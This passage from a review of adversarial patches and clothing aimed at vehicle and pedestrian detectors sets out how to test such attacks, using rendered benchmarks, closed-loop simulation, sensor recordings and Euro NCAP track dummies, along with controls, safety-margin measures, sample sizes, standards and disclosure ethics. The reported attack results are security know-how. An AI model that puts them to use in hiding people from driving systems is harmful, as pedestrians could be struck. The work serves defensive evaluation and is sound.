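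Shrestha and colleagues compared every attack with a control patch of the same size. On four detectors, the adversarial patch was never more than 2.6 percentage points better than its control, and most of the apparent success came from having an object on the vehicle at all. Its lead was larger against some segmentation models, which label each pixel, at up to about 12 points. A test with printed decals found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%, since it could exclude only rates above 13.3%. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

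Aircraft are larger than cars, so they cover more pixels. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) placed patches on or beside aircraft. Average precision fell by up to 88% on detectors the attacker knew and up to 85% on others. These results come from digital images, and the physical tests used scaled-down scenes.

Ships seem to have attracted less work. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed vessel made two YOLO detectors known to the attacker miss the vessel in 6 of 33 and 8 of 35 images. A transformer not used to optimise the patch missed it in only 5–8% of images. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. A hull faces sideways, so this attack is probably more like a painted car door than a roof sheet.

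Work up to 2026 has narrowed the gap in methods between street-level and aerial research, since 3D modelling now covers vehicles seen from overhead and people seen by drones. The physical evidence has improved less. The clearest positive result for printed patterns on full-size vehicles seen from above is still from a 2021 study that used three cars and had no random control.

### What the focus on cars leaves unknown

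Even the evidence on cars is narrow. According to Hull and colleagues, DTA worked less well on shapes more complex than its Tesla. A texture's score on one smooth modern car may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on vans, trailers or a pickup with a ladder on top. If most textures are tested on the same two car bodies, nobody can tell how much of a result is due to the attack and how much to the body.

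The largest gap in research on pedestrians concerns attacks on the models that driving systems use. BEVCA hid a car by making the bird's-eye-view map resemble an empty road. A pedestrian's footprint is about a thirtieth of a car's, so an attacker would have far fewer map cells to make look like empty road, but also far fewer pixels to do it with. It is still unknown which difference matters more, and results on cars can't settle it. Distance errors raise a similar question, since 3D2Fool tested a pedestrian only with a pattern made for cars.

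Fewer published attacks target pedestrians and cyclists than cars, partly because cars were easier to render, compare and put on a turntable. The shortage is therefore not evidence that a driving system detects pedestrians or cyclists reliably. A manufacturer that tested its cars only against the published attacks on driving models would spend most of its effort testing how they detect other cars, and could easily miss a weakness that affects people on foot.

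## How to test attacks on pedestrians and other road users

A sound test of adversarial clothing would show whether a car hits someone it would otherwise have avoided. Most published experiments fall well short of this. In their 2022 survey, Wang and colleagues found that most physical tests used photographs of the object taken from a fixed position, and they called for a uniform test procedure. Driving a self-driving car at a volunteer to see whether it brakes would be too dangerous, so researchers have to build up evidence in four stages: rendered images, closed-loop simulation, recordings from real sensors, and a closed track with soft dummies.

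### From rendered images to a test track

Testing with rendered images requires the fewest resources of any stage and is the best way to cover many conditions. PADetBench, a benchmark by Lian and colleagues, renders each attack in 7,200 combinations of object, weather, place, distance and camera angle. It repeats the same scenes with an unaltered object and with random noise on the object, so changes in light or angle can't explain differences between the results.

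Lian and colleagues ran 23 attacks against up to 48 detectors. Average recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. They suggest this is because most attacks on people use flat patches, whereas the vehicle attacks allow for 3D shape. The strongest attack on people was AdvTexture, which covers all the clothes. The low figure for people therefore reflects weak older attacks and doesn't show that pedestrians are safe. Attacks also did worse than in their original papers, partly because the detectors were newer.

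Rendered images can't show what a car would do, so testers need a closed-loop simulation. In their study of stop signs, Wang and colleagues say it has to include the detector, the rest of the driving software, the car's physical properties (such as how hard it can brake and where its cameras sit), and the traffic situation, including the speed limit and the position of the object. Before any attack, the simulated car should brake reliably for pedestrians in plain clothes. Otherwise, testers will blame the pattern for collisions that would have happened anyway. Even a good simulation can't show whether real cloth and sensors behave like the simulated ones.

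The third stage uses real clothes, real people and a real car's sensors. To record people directly ahead of the car, researchers can keep it parked while volunteers cross in front of it at marked distances. To record from a moving car, they can have a human driver pass volunteers who stand behind a barrier. The researchers then run the recordings through the perception stack and note when it detects each person.

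They can also feed these results back into the simulator, as Wang and colleagues did with their stop signs. That study removed detections at random, but replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would preserve long runs of misses. A recording still doesn't show how the view would have changed if the car had slowed down.

Researchers can drive a car at a dummy on a closed track and see whether the car brakes by itself. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which Europe's main car safety rating uses for such tests, requires a pedestrian dummy to stay within 0.2 km/h of its intended speed and, when it crosses the road, within 5 centimetres of its path. This precision lets researchers repeat almost the same encounter with different clothes on the dummy. The dummies are also built for collisions. Just Auto reports that one recent child dummy has lightweight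 parts and foam around its leg motors, which reduce the risk of damage to the car.

A dummy is an imperfect stand-in for a person. If only its legs move, its shirt won't fold like a walking person's, and testing a thermal attack like Zhu and colleagues' insulated coat would require a dummy heated to body temperature. Researchers can check whether these differences affect detection by recording the dummy and the volunteers in the same clothes from the same parked car. If the detector misses the dummy much more or less often than it misses the people, the track results don't apply to people.

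The earlier stages shouldn't be a strict filter, because a weak result in one doesn't guarantee a weak result in the next. In *Dynamic Deception*, for example, only the walking pedestrians stopped the car, although they caused fewer false detections. Researchers should therefore include a few outfits in the later stages that seem harmless in rendered images. They should also finalise every pattern before testing begins, and test it with people, places and detectors that weren't used to compute it. If the car has a defence, they also need to test an adaptive attack.

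### What has to vary

A pattern that works on one slim adult walking in sunshine may fail on almost everyone else. The table gives a reasonable minimum range of conditions to test.

| What varies | Minimum range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Child, short adult, tall adult, older person with a stoop | Size in the image and outline |
| Pose and gait | Standing, walking, running, arms crossed | Hides or bends the pattern |
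| Fit of the clothes | Close-fitting, loose, partly covered by a bag | Folds and visible area |
| Means of travel | On foot, bicycle, scooter, wheelchair | Different shape, speed and class |
| Occlusion | None, legs hidden, stepping out from behind a parked car | Less time and fewer pixels |
| Distance and speed | From first visibility to contact, at 20, 30 and 50 km/h | Time left to brake |
| Light and weather | Day, low sun, night, rain, fog | Contrast and sensor noise |

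Small changes to a scene can affect a car's braking even without an attack. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes early trials with four cars and a dummy running across the road. The testers changed one thing at a time. They put the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, added a second pedestrian or placed traffic cones beside the road. Some cars that did well in the basic test braked much less effectively after a minor change, such as adding cones or an object that partly hid the pedestrian. Overall, changes in a target's speed, direction or starting position more often had a large effect than changes in how the scene appeared to the sensors.

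An attack test that compares clothes must keep the dummy's movement identical. If the dummy walks slightly faster in the adversarial shirt, the car may brake late because of the faster walk rather than the shirt.

Four bodies, four poses, three fits, three levels of occlusion, three speeds and five kinds of light and weather make 2,160 combinations for people on foot alone. That is too many for a test track, though a simulator can run them all. Euro NCAP handles the same problem by having the manufacturer predict how its car will perform in every cell of a grid of speeds and impact points, then having the laboratory check a few cells chosen at random. Researchers could likewise simulate every combination, publish the predictions and then choose the track tests at random, which would keep them from picking the conditions in which their attack looks best.

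Tests with cyclists need to record detection of the rider and the bicycle separately, since a system may detect only one of them. The Euro NCAP protocol defines dummies for adult and child pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but none for wheelchair users. A research team would have to make one and use recordings of real wheelchair users to show that sensors respond to the dummy as they do to real users.

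### Plain clothes, scrambled patterns and an empty road

Every adversarial outfit needs at least two comparison outfits of the same cut and fabric. One should be plain, and the other should have a random pattern with the same colours, contrast and size of detail, such as a scrambled version of the adversarial pattern. The plain outfit shows how often the car fails to detect the person without an attack. The random pattern shows how much of the effect comes from wearing any bold pattern rather than from the optimisation.

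The random pattern has to match the adversarial one closely. PADetBench uses random noise within a fixed limit, which is a helpful baseline, but such noise can have much lower contrast than an adversarial shirt. If the shirt fools a detector more often than faint noise does, a bold ordinary print might do so too.

Runs with no pedestrian also matter, particularly for creation attacks. In *Dynamic Deception*, the driving agent reported an average of 6 stop signs per run at a junction with neither a stop sign nor pedestrians. The average rose to 22 when two people stood there in ordinary shirts, and to 26 when they wore the adversarial pattern. Without these controls, all 26 reports would seem to be caused by the pattern.

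Testers need to know the detector's ordinary miss rate for each group of road users. Suppose a car misses plainly dressed adults in 5% of approaches and plainly dressed wheelchair users in 20%, and adversarial clothing raises these rates to 15% and 30%. The pattern adds 10 percentage points in both groups, but without the ordinary rates it would seem twice as effective against wheelchair users. They are in more danger mainly because the detector already missed them more often before the attack.

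Counting only people whom the detector found in plain clothes is a fair way to measure the pattern's effect, but it leaves out people the detector already misses. A report should give the miss rates for all three outfits in every group, so that readers can work out both the added risk and the total risk.

### Measures that match the danger

For a pedestrian, it matters whether the car detects her in time to stop. The most direct measure is the distance at first stable detection, meaning the distance from which the system detects her and then doesn't lose her again for long enough to drop her track. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a safety margin:

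margin = distance at first stable detection − stopping distance

The stopping distance at 50 km/h, worked out earlier, is 21 metres, so a car that detects a pedestrian in a plain coat at 45 metres has a margin of 24 metres. If an adversarial coat delays detection to 24 metres, the margin shrinks to 3 metres, but the car still stops in time. A second adversarial coat that delays detection by another 6 metres, to 18 metres, makes the margin negative, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

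The longest undetected interval distinguishes scattered misses from consecutive ones, which the miss rate does not. If a detector misses a person in 10 of 20 frames recorded over two seconds, the miss rate is 50% regardless of the order. If hits and misses alternate, the longest gap is one frame, or 0.1 seconds. If the ten misses are consecutive, the gap is one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The interval should be measured over the distances at which braking can still make a difference, because a gap at 80 metres rarely matters.

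Measuring collision rate and impact speed requires a closed-loop test. Studies should report both because an attack can make a crash worse without making it more likely. Euro NCAP's scoring for crossing pedestrians and cyclists takes impact speed into account. In a test at 60 km/h, the car earns full marks for avoiding contact, three-quarters for hitting the dummy at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h and no marks above that. Attack studies could use the same bands so that readers can compare the results with ordinary safety tests.

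Testers can rarely see what a commercial car's detectors output, but they can measure when the car brakes. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, they find the moment when deceleration passes 3 m/s², then trace back to when it first passed 1 m/s², which counts as the start of braking. The distance to the dummy at that point reflects the combined effect of detection, tracking and planning, so testers can't use it to tell which of the three an attack disturbed.

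The measures usually used in the attack literature are less directly related to the danger. For example, average precision can stay high even when most confidence scores fall below the car's threshold, as in the ARMOR test.

PADetBench makes average recall its main measure, which is a better choice, because one minus recall is simply the share of objects missed. It defines attack success rate as

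1 − (score under attack / score without attack)

A fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a 25% relative drop, and so is a fall from 0.40 to 0.30. In the first case, the attack doubles the share of people missed, from 20% to 40%. In the second, the detector already missed 60% of people before the attack. These figures don't show when the misses occur as the car approaches a person.

The hiPAA score, from the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, goes beyond accuracy and tries to sum up how practical an attack is:

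hiPAA = 0.3 · effectiveness + 0.2 · robustness + 0.2 · stealthiness + 0.1 · aesthetics + 0.1 · practicability + 0.1 · economics

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is the relative loss of accuracy. Thirty people rated how inconspicuous, attractive and practical each attack was. A high economics score means a low cost. The robustness score counts how many of six factors, such as lighting and distance, a study considered, so testing at several distances raises the score even if the attack fails at most of them.

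The total can also rank a weak attack above a strong one. Among attacks on image classifiers, the original adversarial patch from 2017 has an effectiveness of 1.00 and a total of 0.66. A patch from 2020 has an effectiveness of only 0.44 but a total of 0.71, because it looks better and covers more factors. This ranking might interest someone predicting which attack people would use, but it is misleading for road safety, where a patch's appearance can't make up for failing to hide people. The survey warns that fixed weights don't suit every situation and that the accuracy figures come from papers with different test set-ups.

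| Measure | Shows | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | How well scores rank over a dataset | The car's threshold, timing |
| Recall (PADetBench) | Share of people found | Timing, effect on driving |
| hiPAA | Overall appeal of an attack | Danger to the person |
| Distance at first stable detection | Whether there is room to stop | What the planner does |
| Longest undetected interval | Whether a tracker could bridge the gap | What the planner does |
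| Collision rate and impact speed | Harm to the person | Which component failed |

### How many runs a claim needs

An attack that never succeeds in ten runs may still be dangerous. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 26% this is still about 5%, so ten failures rule out only rates above 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. For n runs without a success, the upper limit is

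1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collision | True collision rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A middling result from ten runs is even less precise. The best result in *Dynamic Deception*, five successes in ten runs, is compatible with any true success rate from about 19% to 81%. Each cell in Wang and colleagues' table of pedestrian collisions also rests on ten runs, so the same uncertainty applies.

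Most claims depend on a comparison between two outfits, which takes more runs than estimating one rate. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per outfit, where p₁ and p₂ are the true collision rates with the control and adversarial clothes.

| Control clothes | Adversarial clothes | Runs per outfit, about |
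|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

The third row corresponds to *Dynamic Deception*, in which plain flowers stopped the car in three of ten runs and adversarial flowers in five of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.65, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the two patterns worked equally well. It would have taken about 90 runs with each pattern to tell whether they differed.

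Sixty runs per outfit is a sensible target for a first track test. With three outfits that makes 180 runs, or 30 hours if each takes ten minutes. If the dummy is never hit in plain clothes, the collision rate for that outfit is below 5%, and if it is hit 12 times in adversarial clothes, the rate is between about 11% and 32%. Those results would be clear evidence of danger in the conditions tested but little evidence about the other 2,159 combinations, which is why the track tests need to be combined with the simulation.

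Researchers must count approaches, because frames from the same approach are not independent. If each approach has m frames and the results of any two have a correlation of ρ, then N frames carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten approaches of 25 frames give 250 frames, but at a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 19. A paper that treats all 250 as separate trials will report far too narrow a margin of error. Repeating a simulation has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues based their simulated runs on one set of videos, so running the simulator a thousand times would reduce the random variation between runs but not the uncertainty about what a different pedestrian or a different day would have shown.

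When many outfits are tested at the 5% significance level, about one in 20 useless patterns will appear to work. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the main measure, the comparison and the number of runs before the test, and then repeating any surprising result with new runs. Having the same volunteers wear all three outfits also helps, since it removes differences between people from the comparison.

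### What existing rules require

Euro NCAP's tests are the closest to a ready-made protocol for track testing. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating they belong to as voluntary, so they are not a legal condition for selling a car. The pedestrian scenarios include an adult running from the far side, an adult walking from the near side, a child running out from behind parked cars, an adult walking along the road ahead and an adult crossing where the car turns. In the child scenario, the car drives at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. There are similar scenarios for cyclists.

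The dummies follow ISO 19206, an international standard that makes test targets realistic and repeatable for a car's sensors. It has separate parts for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. AB Dynamics announced in June that its new child dummy could be used in the official Euro NCAP tests (*Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP*, 2026). The standard gives attack researchers a normal pedestrian to compare with, but it doesn't include adversarial clothing.

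Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also rated robustness, meaning how well a car copes with changes to the basic test. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out track tests for some of these changes, such as a pedestrian who crosses at 8 km/h, roadside clutter and glare. The change closest to an attack is "appearance", which covers a different colour, shape or accessory on the same type of road user. Manufacturers support their claims about appearance with data from real driving, and laboratories don't test them. According to Palao and colleagues, the robustness changes together account for about 10% of the score, and ten of them apply to a pedestrian crossing the road, so appearance is worth roughly 1%.

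Ordinary driving data would rarely include an adversarial outfit, and the list of robustness changes doesn't mention one. There would also be too few track runs to detect a moderate effect. For each scenario, the laboratory normally checks three cells from the standard range and two harder ones. With three passes out of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. The 16 groups of pedestrian and cyclist tests total 80 runs, and passing all of them would put the average failure rate below about 4%. That is reasonable for rating ordinary performance, which also draws on the manufacturer's predictions, but it would provide little information about one particular shirt.

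Three other documents deal with safety and security more generally. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough, as when a camera fails to recognise an unusual pedestrian. It leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. The main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, which requires manufacturers to analyse threats and manage the risks throughout a vehicle's life. In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers must have a certified system for managing such risks before their vehicles can be approved. The regulation's annex of threats concentrates on servers, communication links, software updates and access to the vehicle's electronics, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk.

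ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation 155 and ISO 21448 do not prescribe a test with an adversarial object. A manufacturer could include one in its threat analysis under the first two, which cover cybersecurity, but it could also decide that the risk is too small to test. Adversarial clothing is hard to assign to one kind of rule because people may wear it for different reasons. Someone who wears it to make a car crash is an attacker, but for the manufacturer, someone who wears the same shirt to avoid surveillance cameras is closer to the unusual pedestrian of ISO 21448. The car has to stop for both of them, so it would make sense to test the shirt under both kinds of rule.

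Two other standards may help in choosing measures. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 connect model errors to failures of the whole system. Lower confidence scores alone can't establish that connection. Palao and colleagues note that regulation still mostly sets minimum performance at fixed test points and largely leaves out robustness.

### Ethics approval and disclosure

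*Dynamic Deception* cites danger to pedestrians as one reason for testing only in simulation. Soft dummies remove that danger from the track test, but the recordings still involve people, so an ethics board should review the plan before anyone is recruited. Whenever a volunteer is nearby, a person should control the car with automated driving switched off. The barrier and the parked car are needed because a volunteer's safety must never depend on the detection being tested. With a parent's consent, children can take part in recordings made from a parked car, while the child dummy replaces them on the track. Wheelchair users and older people should help plan the sessions, since a route or pose that suits a young student may be tiring or unsafe for them.

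The risk to people outside the study is easier to overlook. On a public street, a volunteer in adversarial clothing could affect passing cars that aren't part of the test. The team should therefore record on closed ground, keep track of every garment, and destroy or lock them all away afterwards. Recordings that show faces or number plates also need the usual privacy protection.

A team that finds a working attack on a commercial car should tell the manufacturer before publishing. In software security, researchers often allow about 90 days for a fix. Fixing a perception model may require new training data and a full round of safety tests, which can justify a longer period if it has an end date. The team should also send the manufacturer the attack pattern, the recordings and the test conditions, because it can't reproduce the failure without them.

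Other researchers need enough detail to check the result, but publishing a print-ready file of the pattern would let anyone copy the attack. The paper can give the method, the controls and all the results, while independent laboratories receive the pattern under an agreement. Delaying publication is harder to defend if the random pattern or the plain clothes also caused collisions, because people are then already at risk in clothes they own, and secrecy protects the manufacturer more than it protects them.
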